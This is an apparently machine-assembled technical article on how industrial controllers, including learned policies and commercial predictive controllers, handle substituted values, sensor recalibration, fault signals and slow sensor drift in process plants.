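Holding the last good value suits short interruptions such as validation runs. For longer outages the soft sensor is usually better, with laboratory results used to correct it rather than replace it. The soft sensor has no fixed expiry time, but a change in the plant can bias its estimates. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) notes that new sampling and retraining after such a change can take hours or days, during which the biased estimates may affect control, alarms and production schedules.

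These errors can grow if the controller acts on the substitute. The last good value and the fixed default stay constant, so integral action keeps moving the valve unless the substitute equals the setpoint. A cautious default makes this worse. If the setpoint is 5.0 and the default is 6.0, the controller keeps purifying the product further until it reaches a limit. With either substitute, operators need to hold the valve or remove the variable from the predictive controller. A model estimate responds to valve moves, so the loop can stay in automatic.

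### When the analyzer returns

Suppose the soft sensor drifts during a 12-hour outage and ends up reading 0.6 too low. The controller has held the estimated impurity at 5.0, so the true impurity is 5.6. The analyzer comes back and reports 5.6. With λ = 1, the estimate jumps by 0.6. A PI controller with a gain of 10 percentage points of valve opening per unit of impurity immediately moves the valve by 6 points, although nothing in the process has just changed.

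With λ = 0.3, the first jump is only 0.18 and the valve moves by 1.8 points. Siang and colleagues say that plants usually filter the correction to avoid disturbing the controller. But the filter leaves the product off target for longer. After five results, or 50 minutes with a 10-minute cycle, the estimate is still 0.1 too low.

The first results after maintenance may be wrong if air or calibration gas remains in the sample line, so it is safer to wait for several consistent results before updating the correction, and then to change it gradually. If the product is close to a safety or quality limit, an operator may have to accept a larger valve movement to move it away from the limit sooner.

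### What changes for a learned controller

A learned controller may be unable to distinguish a substituted value from a measurement, because the data link can drop the quality flag. Siang and colleagues warn that a tag that appears to contain a raw measurement may hold a calculated, filtered or spliced value. The model treats a ten-hour-old result and a fresh one alike unless engineers add an input that marks substituted values.

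The soft sensor also shares errors with the controller's other inputs. Suppose a policy opens a valve by 4 points for each extra degree at the top of a column and by 10 points for each extra unit of impurity. The thermometer there then develops a bias of +1 °C. While the analyzer works, the bias opens the valve by 4 points before the plant responds. During an outage, the analyzer is replaced by a soft sensor that uses the same thermometer and adds 0.3 units of impurity per degree. The bias raises its estimate by 0.3 units, which opens the valve by another 3 points. The high temperature and high impurity appear consistent with each other, but both errors come from one instrument.

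When the analyzer comes back online, a policy that uses recent changes as inputs responds to the jump in the reading as well as to its new level, as it does when a bias suddenly appears.

Substituted values also enter the archive used for training. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* recommends removing outliers and missing values first, but a substituted value is usually neither. If a fifth of the impurity records are old results unrelated to the present temperatures, a linear model underestimates the effect of temperature by about a fifth. Laboratory data can have the same problem on a larger scale, because a weekly result retrieved as hourly data fills 168 rows with a single measurement.

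Archived soft-sensor estimates cause a different error by making a new model look more accurate than it is. Suppose the model's root-mean-square error is 0.30 against real analyzer results, but a fifth of the test data are estimates from the old soft sensor, which the new model reproduces exactly. The measured error falls to 0.27 even though the model has not improved. To avoid this, engineers can use the analyzer's status records and maintenance log to keep only test data from times when the analyzer delivered a new, valid result.

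## Recalibration, instrument replacement and tag changes

Technicians also record recalibrations and instrument replacements in the maintenance log. Even a correct repair can disturb a learned controller. Suppose the thermometer on a distillation column's feed read 0.8 °C too high throughout the training period. The model learned how much steam the column needs at each reading, so it allows for the error. A technician then recalibrates the thermometer, and the reading drops by 0.8 °C although the feed temperature has not changed. If the readings had a standard deviation of 0.2 °C in the training data, this is a shift of four standard deviations in one step.

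Suppose the policy opens the steam valve by 1.5 percentage points for each standard deviation that the feed seems to cool. A repair that makes the feed seem four standard deviations cooler then opens the valve by 6 points. If each point heats the column by 0.1 °C, the column runs 0.6 °C too hot. Feedback from a working column thermometer, with a loop gain of 4, would reduce this error to 0.12 °C, but the feed input stays far from its old average until someone changes the model or the input.

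Sculley, Holt and colleagues warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, based on their experience at Google, that a model using a miscalibrated signal has probably fitted the miscalibration, so silently correcting the signal has sudden consequences for the model.

The clearest published case from a working installation is in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which describes a learned controller that DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane tested in two facilities. When only one chiller is running, the thermometer at its outlet should agree with the one in the shared supply pipe. The sensors had drifted apart, and recalibrating the chiller thermometers made their readings jump. The system produced only about 300 training samples a day, so data on the new scale accumulated slowly. The controller still reduced energy use by about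 9% and 13% in the two facilities. The live tests were too short, and outside conditions too variable, to measure how the jump affected performance.

### How each change affects the reading

*Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) describes the response of a dissolved-oxygen probe as a straight line, signal = β₀ + β₁ × concentration. A zero calibration corrects β₀ and shifts every reading by the same amount. A span calibration corrects β₁, so the shift grows with the quantity measured. A span correction made at low load can therefore look harmless until the plant returns to full load.

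In the table, the process stays at a true 75 °C throughout.

| Change | Reading before | Reading after | What restores the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero calibration removes a bias of +0.8 °C | 75.8 | 75.0 | Adding 0.8 |
| Span calibration removes a gain error of +2% | 76.5 | 75.0 | Multiplying by 1.02 |
| Transmitter range goes from 0–100 to 0–150 °C, DCS keeps the old scale | 75 | 50 | Multiplying by 1.5 |
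| Unit goes from °C to °F | 75 | 167 | The conversion formula |
| Sensor moves to a spot 2 °C warmer | 75 | 77 | Subtracting 2, if the gap stays constant |
| Tag points to another vessel | 75 | The other vessel's temperature | Only the right connection |

The range error arises because the transmitter and the DCS each store a copy of the range. On the new range, 75 °C is half of full scale, so the transmitter sends 12 mA. The DCS still converts 12 mA to half of 100 °C and shows 50 °C. A PI loop with a setpoint of 75 °C then adds heat until the reading returns to 75 °C, when the true temperature is 112.5 °C. A high-temperature alarm set at 90 °C on the same tag would not sound until the true temperature reached 135 °C.

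Updating both copies keeps the reading in degrees correct, but it changes the input to a learned controller that receives the signal as a percentage of range. At 75 °C, that input falls from 75% to 50%.

Unit errors are easiest to miss when the two units give similar numbers. A change from Celsius to Fahrenheit is usually obvious, but wastewater analyzers can report either ammonium or the nitrogen in it, and both numbers are plausible because 10 mg/L of ammonium contains 7.8 mg/L of nitrogen. In the cooling project, the researchers found that some sensors used different units from the constants in the controller's limits.

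A new type of sensor can change the response time as well as the scale. If a replacement thermometer sits in a heavier thermowell, it responds more slowly, so a policy that uses recent changes in temperature reacts late even though the steady readings match. The cooling researchers point out that even perfectly calibrated thermometers may disagree because they measure the water at slightly different places.

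Tag errors can start with the wiring. In the forum thread *level transmitter calibration*, a level signal had moved to another input slot, and the operator's screen showed 50% when the transmitter read full scale. One reply recommended checking the transmitter first, then feeding a known current into the new slot and comparing the reading at each later stage. This test finds scaling errors, but it doesn't detect a tag connected to the wrong instrument if that instrument works. To find that error, someone has to change the real process, or heat the sensor itself, and see whether the right tag responds.

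### How the controllers respond to a recalibration

Suppose the column's own thermometer reads 0.8 °C high. With a setpoint of 150 °C, the column actually runs at 149.2 °C. After recalibration, the reading drops to 149.2 °C.

A PI loop adds steam until the reading returns to 150 °C, which brings the column to a true 150 °C. The operator sees the reading dip once and recover. MPC reaches the same temperature by lowering its disturbance estimate by 0.8.

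A fixed learned policy without integral action corrects only part of the error. With a loop gain of 4 it raises the temperature by 0.64 °C, to 149.84 °C, and with a loop gain of 1 the temperature settles at 149.6 °C. The remaining error persists until someone retrains the policy or rescales its input. These figures also assume that the network responds as usual to a reading four standard deviations from its average, and it may not.

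Repairing a sensor can also cause errors in a conventional loop. If laboratory results had led the operators to raise the setpoint to 150.8 °C to compensate for the faulty thermometer, the PI loop would hold a true 150.8 °C after the repair. An operator can correct that by changing one number, whereas a learned policy's compensation may be spread over thousands of weights.

A small step change in a sensor reading can also disable a policy completely. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) trained policies to make a simulated four-legged robot walk, then added a constant 0.1 to one joint-angle reading. They compare this to a failure of homing, the routine that sets a joint's zero position. None of the policies could walk with the offset, and none recovered without further learning.

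The researchers then let the policies keep learning. Each policy combined several networks into a joint decision that gave more weight to the confident ones, and each network learned to copy that decision. Policies whose networks had each trained on a random part of the inputs recovered almost fully over 100 episodes, because some networks did not depend on the shifted reading, while those whose networks all saw every input did not recover. A walking robot is much less stable than most process plants, so the collapse probably overstates the danger to a distillation column. Recovery also required the policy to keep failing while it learned, which a plant could not allow.

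### When a learned controller copes

A controller handles recalibration better if its training data cover several calibration cycles. Suppose the feed thermometer drifts steadily from 0 to +0.8 °C between services, and the training data contain many such cycles. The drift raises the input's standard deviation from 0.2 to about 0.31 °C. The average bias is 0.4 °C, so a recalibration moves the input from 1.3 standard deviations above its average to 1.3 below. Both values lie well within the training data.

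The drawback is a weaker response to real changes. In a simple linear model, the drift reduces the weight on this thermometer to about 43% of what an exact sensor would get. Adding the time since the last calibration as an input can restore some of the lost weight, provided the sensor drifts at a similar rate in each cycle.

Public datasets are of little use for such training. C-MAPSS, a widely used set of simulated aircraft-engine records, contains no calibration events, so *Transformer-Based Predictive Maintenance for Risk-Aware Instrument Calibration* (2026) added them. It let selected sensors drift to a threshold, reset them to their starting level plus noise, and repeated this up to three times per engine. Some resets used altered data from early in another engine's record to imitate an imperfect recalibration.

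The effect of a sensor fault also depends on the type of model. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* trained soft sensors on normal runs of a mineral thickener, a tank in which solids settle out of slurry, then tested them with a biased pressure sensor, a wrongly scaled flow signal and a delayed pressure signal. The average error of a recurrent network rose from 0.027 on a normal run to 2.341 with these faults, while that of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, rose only from 0.047 to 0.051. This may be partly because a tree's output changes only when an input crosses one of its thresholds.

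A policy trained on a simulator with exact readings doesn't learn the real sensor's bias, so recalibrating that sensor brings the policy's input closer to its training data. The butadiene column at Yokkaichi may have benefited from this, because its policy learned on a simulator, although engineers built that simulator from plant data.

In its 2023 release, Yokogawa says the same control model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. In a later account, it adds that a new, more stable version went into service in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day test, so the model did change. The ENEOS Materials manager quoted by Control Global reports no model-related problems through the regular shutdowns and maintenance since then. This is encouraging, but neither company says which sensors technicians recalibrated or how far the readings moved.

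### Carrying a model over to the new scale

Calibration transfer means adapting a model to a changed instrument without starting again. According to *Non-Imaging Optical Tactile Sensors for Robotics* (2026), a review of touch sensors, correcting the zero and gain is enough if the change is repeatable and the shape of the response and the relations between channels stay the same. Otherwise, engineers need new data and a new model of the response. By this rule, recalibrating a thermometer requires only a correction, while moving it to another part of the column may require retraining the model.

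The correction can be quick when engineers can apply a known input. *DexSkin* (2025), a paper on a touch-sensitive robot skin, reports that replacing a sensor could invalidate earlier data and trained networks. The researchers put the old and new sensors under the same air pressure in a three-minute procedure, then converted the readings from one to the other. This improved an existing policy's performance on the new sensor.

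If no known input is available, engineers can run the old and new instruments in parallel. This requires a second mounting point and an old instrument that still works. The gain is also hard to estimate this way when the plant is steady. If the temperature changes by only 0.4 °C during the comparison, and the difference between the two sensors' changes is uncertain by 0.02 °C, the gain is uncertain by 5%. If the temperature later changes by 20 °C, a 5% error in the gain would put the measured change off by 1 °C.

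If the old and new instruments never run together, comparing each with other sensors can still reveal the offset between them. In *Millikelvin-precision temperature sensing for advanced cryogenic detectors* (2025), the main reference thermometer began to drift during a calibration campaign and the team replaced it. They compared both thermometers with three secondary ones and, after correcting for the old thermometer's drift, put the offset at −9.19 ± 0.13 thousandths of a degree. That drift had grown from 0.07 to 0.22 thousandths of a degree per immersion in the cold bath.

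In the feed example, offset alignment means adding 0.8 °C to the repaired reading before it enters the model. This returns the input to its old scale and the valve to its old position. But if engineers apply the same offset to the column's own thermometer, the controller keeps the column at 149.2 °C, so they also have to raise the setpoint to 150.8 °C on the model's scale. They must revise the offset after every later calibration, and operators now see a different number from the one the model uses. Sculley and colleagues describe a similar problem when teams keep an old version of a signal for existing models, since the old version can go stale and somebody has to maintain both.

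A better long-term remedy is to correct the archive and retrain the model. If the thermometer was exact at the start and technicians found it reading 0.8 °C high six months later, a steady drift implies an error of about 0.4 °C at three months. Engineers can subtract the estimated error from each archived reading. But if a knock in the fifth month caused the whole error, this correction adds errors to four months of accurate readings. The thermometer will also drift again before the next service, so the retrained model will still receive inaccurate readings.

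For a soft sensor, the usual correction from laboratory results may be enough. If the soft sensor is linear, an offset in one input shifts its estimate by a constant, which the correction removes. *Soft Sensor Change Point Detection and Root Causal Analysis* treats a sudden change in the estimates as a sign of changed process conditions that may require a new model. Recalibrating an input can cause the same jump without any change in the process, so it makes sense to check the maintenance log before rebuilding the model. For the refinery cracking unit described in the previous section, the researchers thought a simple bias update would probably be enough even after operating conditions seemed to have changed.

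Several methods search for the correction automatically. *Correcting Sensor-Induced Distribution Drift with Wasserstein Adversarial Learning* (2026) searches for the calibration errors that would explain why a physics detector's data no longer match earlier data. In a plant, though, a recalibrated thermometer and a colder feed can shift the data in the same way. The thickener study reduces this ambiguity by using a large language model to judge from maintenance records and shift logs whether a bias, a scaling change or a process change is most likely. The system then limits the correction, and uses the original model when the evidence is weak. Under the sensor faults, it reduced the recurrent network's error by 25%, which left the error far above normal, and slightly increased XGBoost's error.

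Wang, Lu and colleagues, in *From Data to Decision*, aim to recalibrate less often, because each recalibration interrupts the data. Their model used the relations between wastewater sensors' signals to correct for drift and kept accuracy above 95% for 50 days, but only in a one-litre reactor.

### Holds and management of change

During a calibration, a technician may send 4, 12 and 20 mA through the loop. A controller left running would interpret these as the bottom, middle and top of the temperature range. Plants can avoid this by holding the valve or handing the loop to an operator until the work is finished. The hold does not remove the step that recalibration causes in the reading, so engineers need to apply any offset before they release the controller. If the policy uses a history of readings, they should also wait until its window contains only readings taken after the calibration.

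All this depends on someone telling the model's engineers about the work. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires US plants with large quantities of these chemicals to have written procedures for managing changes to equipment. It exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that "satisfies the design specification". *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes the same exemption from a 2004 American standard for safety systems. If the specification allows an error of ±1 °C, a thermometer that reads 0.8 °C high and an exact one both satisfy it. Replacing one with the other then needs no review, although it shifts the learned controller's input by four standard deviations.

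The same US rules require plants to record each inspection and test of their controls and sensors, with the date, the instrument's serial number and the results. Engineers can match these records to the training data by date and tag. But the rules do not require the results to include the size of the error, and engineers cannot correct archived data with only a note that the sensor passed.

A plant can close the gap with a register that lists, for each tag, the models that read it and the range and unit each model requires. Sculley and colleagues describe software at Google that labels data sources and traces which models depend on them. They also warn of undeclared consumers, systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. The register therefore has to include indirect users, because a technician who recalibrates a thermometer may know about the control loop but not about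 the soft sensor that reads the same tag, or the policy that reads the soft sensor's output.

A full review of every calibration would overwhelm most maintenance teams, since some pH probes need calibrating every few weeks. A plant could require a review only when the correction exceeds, say, half a standard deviation of the model's input, or 0.1 °C for the feed thermometer. Changes of range, unit, location or tag would always need a review, because even if the reading barely shifts on the day of the change, the error could be large at another operating point.

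## How control systems and commercial predictive controllers handle bad values

A register of tags helps with planned changes, but most instruments fail without warning. For those failures, plants rely on automatic checks, many of which predate learned control. The instrument tests itself, the control system tests each value it receives, and the controller follows preset rules when it must work without one.

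### What an instrument can report about itself

Under the NE 43 convention described in the first section, a transmitter signals a failure by sending a current outside the measuring range, but only if it can detect the failure. Vaisala's *Default mA output value* covers a refractometer, an instrument that measures a liquid's concentration from how the liquid bends light. Engineers can choose a fault current, such as 3.0 or 22 mA, which the instrument always sends if its sensor is missing or has a short circuit. If the output represents concentration, the instrument also sends the fault current when the prism is coated. A transmitter can't detect from the signal that its thermocouple reads 3 °C high, so it keeps sending a normal current.

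The DCS also has to recognize the fault current, and manufacturers have used different levels. According to the instrumentation website Inst Tools, some transmitters may signal a failure with 3.75 mA and others with 3.6 mA or less. A DCS with its failure threshold set at 3.6 mA would treat 3.75 mA as a measurement and show 46.9 °C on our thermocouple's range of 50 to 250 °C. A forum post, *What is NAMUR NE 43 in 4-20mA signal?*, says that the current must last at least four seconds before it counts as a failure, to avoid false alarms. If the DCS keeps converting the current to degrees during those seconds, 3.0 mA appears as 37.5 °C, and a fast heating loop starts to open its steam valve.

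The wrong threshold can also shut down a healthy plant. Sensia's *Preventing False Trips in Legacy Trusted AADvance Systems* describes an emergency shutdown at a petroleum complex in the Middle East during work to replace pressure switches with transmitters. The operations team had forced a healthy value for one transmitter into the shutdown program. When the line lost pressure, the transmitter's current dipped, and the input card compared it with an old fault threshold that did not follow NAMUR's levels. The forced value did not prevent the shutdown because the card used the raw current.

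A second NAMUR recommendation, NE 107, sorts an instrument's self-diagnosis into four categories. The table combines descriptions from the instrument maker Endress+Hauser and from Process Technology Online's *more efficient maintenance of field devices*.

| Status | Is the signal valid? | Example or meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | No | The device has malfunctioned |
| Function check | Temporarily not | A technician forces the output during a loop test |
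| Out of specification | Doubtful | The device is operating outside its permitted limits |
| Maintenance required | Yes | A pH sensor is near the end of its life |

The "function check" status could solve one of the calibration problems in the previous section. ABB says this status covers periods when someone is working on the instrument. If the DCS receives it, the DCS can hold the valve while the technician sends test currents, even if nobody has told the operator about the work.

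Many controllers never receive NE 107 status. Inst Tools notes that it depends on digital communication, so a DCS connected only to the 4–20 mA current does not get it. Process Technology Online reports that NE 107 had reached most asset management systems, which maintenance departments use, but only some process control systems. A warning can therefore reach maintenance staff without reaching the controller. Users can also configure the diagnostics, according to a Yokogawa manual (2016), so the same fault may produce a different status at another plant.

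### Flags, limits and filters in the control system

In the OPC standard, a value's quality flag combines a level (good, uncertain or bad) with a reason, such as a sensor failure or a lost connection. Foundation Fieldbus, a digital network for field instruments, uses similar levels and also marks values that have reached a limit.

A good flag means that the system obtained the value in a normal way, so a biased reading from a working transmitter is still flagged as good. OPC also classes a number that an operator types in to replace a disconnected input as good, with "local override" as the reason. A program that reads only the main quality level, and not the reason, cannot distinguish that number from a measurement. Engineers have to decide how to handle uncertain values. Foundation Fieldbus has an option to treat them as good, which keeps more loops in automatic but lets those loops act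 on doubtful readings.

*Sensor Fault Detection and Identification in a Pilot Plant Under Process Control* (Afonso, Ferreira and Castro) mentions two further checks that industry widely accepts. One tests whether a value lies within acceptable limits, and the other measures how far it has moved since the last reading.

Range limits have to allow for startup and shutdown. If a column normally runs at 150 °C but starts cold, the limits might be 10 and 200 °C, and a bias of up to 50 °C would pass in normal operation. Engineers can apply tighter limits once the column is hot, but these still have to leave room for real disturbances.

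A rate check can work in several ways, with quite different results. Suppose the limit is 2 °C per minute, the DCS takes one reading a minute, and a sudden bias moves the reading from 150 to 153 °C.

- If the program compares each reading with the previous raw reading, it rejects the first 153 and accepts the second, because nothing changed between them. The bias reaches the controller one minute late.
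- If the program compares each reading with the last accepted value, it rejects 153 until someone intervenes. This keeps the bias out, but if the column really has heated up, the controller is left with a frozen 150 °C.
- If the program lets the accepted value move by at most 2 °C per minute, the controller receives 152 °C and then 153 °C.

A filter handles short errors more smoothly. If it adds 80% of its previous output to 20% of the new reading, a one-reading spike of 10 °C moves the output by only 2 °C. A lasting bias passes through gradually, with 89% of it reaching the output after ten readings. Filters also delay real changes, which is how the median filter in the building simulation described earlier made decisions worse.

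| Defence | What it catches | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fault current | Cut wires and faults the instrument can diagnose | Wrong values within the measuring range |
| Quality flag | Lost connections and reported failures | Undiagnosed bias, drift and typed-in values |
| Range check | Physically absurd values | Any error that stays between the limits |
| Rate check | Large jumps | Drift, small steps and stuck readings |
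| Filter | Most of a brief spike | Bias and drift, after a delay |

When a check rejects a value, the DCS can hold the last good value for a short time and then switch the loop to manual, which leaves the valve where it is. The hold has to be brief because integral action can keep moving the valve, as it can with a frozen reading. A fixed valve position suits a steady column but not a filling tank, where engineers may instead choose a fallback action such as closing the inlet.

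### What commercial predictive controllers do with a failed input

A predictive controller has more ways to respond to a lost measurement than a single loop does, because it still has many others. According to Qin and Badgwell, a typical product reads a status along with every value at each step, then works out which variables it can still control and which it can still adjust. They list five general objectives of model predictive control in order of importance, and the last is to control as much of the plant as possible after signals fail.

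| What fails | What the controller loses | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled variable | Feedback on that variable | Uses a prediction or removes the variable |
| Manipulated variable | One way of moving the plant | Treats it as a measured disturbance |
| Disturbance variable | Advance warning | Ignores it and relies on feedback |
| Any variable marked critical | A measurement or valve the engineers consider essential | Switches off |

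Qin and Badgwell describe how two products, Honeywell's RMPCT and AspenTech's DMCplus, handle a failed controlled variable. If the variable is not critical, both replace the reading with the model's prediction, and RMPCT drops the variable from its objectives if the failure lasts longer than a set period. If the variable is critical, both controllers switch off immediately.

Like a soft sensor's estimate, the prediction responds to the controller's own moves, which makes it safer than the last good value. But it reflects only the causes in the model. If wet insulation cools the column, the prediction stays at the setpoint and the controller does nothing.

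AspenTech's documentation differs from the survey. Cuadrado Alvarado's student project on a laboratory plant, *Puesta en marcha de herramienta de control DMC en una planta de laboratorio*, reproduces the company's list of DMCplus settings from around version 6.0. A controlled variable becomes "bad" if its measurement status is bad, if its value falls outside engineer-set validity limits, or if the operator takes it out of service. The controller then cannot use it for prediction or control. The limit on how many cycles a prediction may replace a reading applies only to intermittent signals, such as those from analyzers, and AspenTech tells engineers to omit it for continuous ones. The rules may have changed between versions, so an engineer needs the manual for the version the plant runs.

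Suppose an analyzer delivers a result every 10 minutes, the controller runs once a minute, and the countdown limit is 25 cycles. The controller uses its prediction between results. If the results due at minutes 10 and 20 do not arrive, the variable turns bad at minute 26. An outside program has to signal each new result. If it also sends that signal for repeats of an old result, the countdown restarts each time and never runs out.

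A manipulated variable usually counts as failed when the controller can no longer move it, for instance because an operator has switched its flow loop to manual. If the flow measurement still works, the controller treats the flow as a disturbance and allows for the operator's changes. Qin and Badgwell add that if the lower-level loop has reached its limit, the controller may still move it away from that limit. A bias in the flowmeter triggers neither rule, because the flow loop appears to be following its setpoint.

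DMCplus leaves a disturbance variable with a bad status out of its predictions. In the earlier example of a column that needs 2 kg/h of steam for each m³/h of feed, the controller would not respond at first to a feed rise of 5 m³/h. The column would head towards a temperature 1 °C too low until feedback from its thermometer corrected the steam. Losing the feed reading is often a smaller problem than keeping a badly wrong one, which would make the controller add steam that the column doesn't need.

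Removing a variable can make the control problem harder. Qin and Badgwell describe a 1988 simulation of a refinery regenerator, where a controller managed flue gas composition and two temperatures. When the oxygen analyzer failed, only the temperatures remained, and they responded almost identically to the available moves. A supervisory program detected this and controlled only the flue gas temperature. The controller made erratic adjustments when that program was switched off.

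For example, suppose one unit of the first move raises both temperatures by 1 °C, and one unit of the second raises them by 1.0 and 0.9 °C. If the first thermometer develops a bias of +0.5 °C, the controller acts to lower that reading by 0.5 °C without changing the other. This requires raising the first move by 4.5 units and cutting the second by 5. A bias that would barely matter in a single loop therefore produces two large, opposing moves. RMPCT avoids this by not controlling directions in which the plant hardly responds, and DMCplus avoids it by penalizing large moves.

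The default settings tend to keep a controller running when values go bad. In DMCplus, variables are not critical unless an engineer marks them, and the controller needs only one good controlled variable and one good manipulated variable to stay on. APMonitor's *CRITICAL* page describes a similar switch in another control package, also off by default, that returns control to the operator if a measurement goes bad. Safe behaviour therefore depends on someone having decided, for each variable, whether the plant can tolerate its failure.

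None of these rules catches a silent fault. Qin and Badgwell write that fault handling in most products covers only complete failures that go beyond set limits, and that the software generally does not detect bias or drift within them. DMCplus can help engineers spot drift. It calculates the prediction minus the reading at each cycle and keeps a running total, which AspenTech recommends monitoring. If a thermometer drifts upwards by 0.1 °C a day, the error in each one-minute cycle is about 0.00007 °C, too small to notice, but after 30 days the total reaches −3 °C. A real disturbance or a poor model can produce the same total. Initializing the predictions resets it, so a restart can erase the evidence of an old drift.

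### How learned controllers compare

Where the learned model sits strongly affects how a controller handles bad values. If a neural network replaces only the plant model inside MPC, the surrounding program can keep its status codes, limits and critical switches. Two products in Qin and Badgwell's survey also restrict the network itself. Aspen Target uses only the linear part of its model when conditions fall outside its training data. Process Perfecter limits how strongly the model's outputs can respond to its inputs, which also limits the effect of a small sensor error on the predictions.

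A policy that goes straight from readings to valve positions has none of these rules unless engineers add them.

| Question | Commercial MPC | Learned policy on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Does the quality flag reach it? | Yes, with each value | Only if engineers supply it as an input |
| Can engineers remove one input without retraining? | Usually, within the rules above | Not reliably |
| Is the response to a failed input written down? | Yes, in the settings | No, it depends on the trained weights |
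| Can the operator see the response? | Yes, if the screen displays the status | Only its effect on the valves |

Removing an input is easy in most of the surveyed products because each controlled variable's reading corrects only that variable's predictions, so losing it does not change the predictions for the others. Some products use a Kalman filter, which combines the readings, but an operator can still drop one by raising its assumed error variance. In the earlier example of two thermometers with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, raising the first one's variance a thousandfold cuts its weight to about 0.01 and gives the rest to the second.

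A trained policy has no equivalent setting. An engineer can replace the missing reading with its training average, but the policy then responds as if the sensor had stuck at that value, because it does not shift weight from the missing sensor to the healthy one. Special training can prepare a policy for missing inputs, but an engineer cannot assume that an existing policy has had it.

AspenTech recommends showing each variable's status on the operator's screen and letting operators take a variable out of service. At every cycle, DMCplus resets a timer in the DCS to 2.5 times the controller's normal interval. If a controller that runs every minute stops, the timer expires 150 seconds after its last reset and can trigger an alarm.

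Public accounts of working learned controllers contain much less detail. The safeguards on the butadiene column at Yokkaichi, described in the first section, protect the plant from an extreme move and let the operator take over. The accounts do not cover whether the policy receives quality flags, what replaces a rejected reading, or how long the policy may run on the replacement. The companies may well have such rules, but they have not published enough for another plant to copy or check them.

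With written rules, an engineer investigating a problem can look up why DMCplus switched off and change one limit without affecting the others. However, the rules may not have been tested for every combination of available variables. With 10 controlled and 5 manipulated variables, each either available or not, there are 32,768 combinations. Qin and Badgwell say that checking all the resulting control problems in advance is nearly impossible, so products check the remaining problem at each step.

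Learned models are useful because they can catch faulty values that pass these rules. A range check looks at one temperature, while a model can compare it with the pressure, the feed and the other temperatures. The virtual sensors for ventilation units described earlier found biases this way when the readings looked normal. However, training a policy only for good control does not particularly encourage it to learn such comparisons, and it may rely on the faulty sensor instead. Relations between inputs are therefore more useful in a separate model that estimates each reading from the others.

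### A validation layer in front of the model

A validation layer is a program between the data server and the learned controller that combines the fixed rules with such a model. A typical design would work like this:

1. Reject any value with a bad flag, and look up the reason for an uncertain or forced one.
2. Apply the range and rate limits.
3. Compare the value with an estimate based on other instruments.
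4. If the value fails a test, send the policy the estimate, start a countdown and show the operator both numbers.
5. If the countdown ends, or if the input is critical, hand control to PI loops or to the operator.

The policy always receives a complete set of inputs, so it doesn't need retraining to handle missing values. Engineers can still read the rules, and step 3 compares instruments with each other, which conventional limits do not do.

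Afonso and colleagues built a layer of this kind in front of PI controllers on a pilot plant, an 80-litre tank that mixed hot and cold water. The controllers acted every six seconds. A faulty sensor makes the data inconsistent with a model of the tank, so a program continually re-estimated the model's constants and raised an alarm when their variance changed sharply. It then compared each reading with a Kalman filter's estimate to find the faulty sensor, disconnected it and gave the controller the estimate instead.

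The researchers imposed 11 faults on the level and temperature sensors during a run of almost 12 hours. The program detected all of them, usually within two or three readings, and did not flag a sharp real change in the level as a fault. In two cases the level drifted slightly while the controller used the estimate, partly because the estimate depended on an imprecise flowmeter.

The experiment is encouraging because it used real equipment under feedback control, which few studies of the time did. But the faults were sudden errors of 15% to 50%. The smallest temperature fault was 20% of the normal 29 °C, or almost 6 °C. The method also assumed that only one sensor fails at a time and relied on a good model of a simple tank.

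The comparison in step 3 also limits which biases the layer can catch. Suppose a policy moves a valve by 4 percentage points per °C, and the plant can tolerate a valve error of 3 points. The layer then has to reject any bias above 0.75 °C. If the estimate is typically wrong by 1 °C, a threshold that tight would often reject healthy readings. Engineers would have to raise it to perhaps 3 °C, and a bias just below that could move the valve by almost 12 points without triggering an alarm before feedback responded.

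## Why anomaly detectors miss slow drift

A sensor that drifts by a few hundredths of a unit a day can take weeks to reach a validation layer's threshold, and the controller uses its readings all that time. Many plants and research projects therefore add statistical detectors, which combine many inputs and can react to smaller errors. These detectors often catch a sudden bias quickly but can miss a slow drift for weeks.

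### What the detectors calculate

**Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds the few patterns, called components, that account for most of the joint variation in healthy readings. For each new set of readings *x*, it calculates a score *t* for each component and rebuilds the readings from those scores alone, which gives *x̂*. Two numbers then measure how unusual the readings are:

T² = *t*₁²/λ₁ + *t*₂²/λ₂ + … (one term for each component)

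SPE = (*x*₁ − *x̂*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *x̂*₂)² + … (one term for each reading)

Here λ is the variance of a score in healthy data. T² grows when the plant moves far along its usual patterns, and the squared prediction error (SPE) grows when the readings break those patterns. An alarm sounds if either number exceeds its limit, which might be set so that 99% of healthy readings stay below it.

Suppose two thermometers have a correlation of 0.9 and the detector keeps one component, in which both readings rise and fall together. If one thermometer develops a bias while the plant is at its average, SPE passes its 99% limit when the bias reaches 1.15 standard deviations of the reading, and T² passes its own at 5.0. If the correlation were only 0.5, SPE would not pass its limit until the bias reached 2.6 standard deviations, so SPE works best on instruments that normally agree closely.

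**An autoencoder** is a neural network that compresses the readings into fewer numbers and then rebuilds them. Its score, much like SPE, is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt readings, but the network can learn curved patterns. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that PCA and linear autoencoders can perfectly rebuild readings that lie far from all the training data, and reports similar failures in nonlinear networks. If both thermometers drift upwards together, SPE stays at zero. T² eventually detects this drift, but an autoencoder judged only on its rebuilding error has no equivalent check. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) notes that researchers still do not fully understand when such detectors are reliable.

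**An ensemble** is a group of models trained separately for the same task. The usual measure of their disagreement is the variance of their *M* predictions:

disagreement = [(*f*₁ − average)² + … + (*f*_M − average)²] / *M*

A high value suggests that the models are working outside what they learned.

**A prediction interval** is a range that should contain the next reading with a chosen probability. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on predictive maintenance, gives the standard method for building a conformal interval, whose width is based on past errors. For a 90% interval, engineers collect the model's errors on, say, 99 healthy readings, ignore their signs and sort them by size. The 90th smallest becomes the half-width *q*, and the interval extends *q* above and below the prediction. The 90% guarantee requires the new data to be exchangeable with the old, meaning that shuffling them together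 would make no statistical difference.

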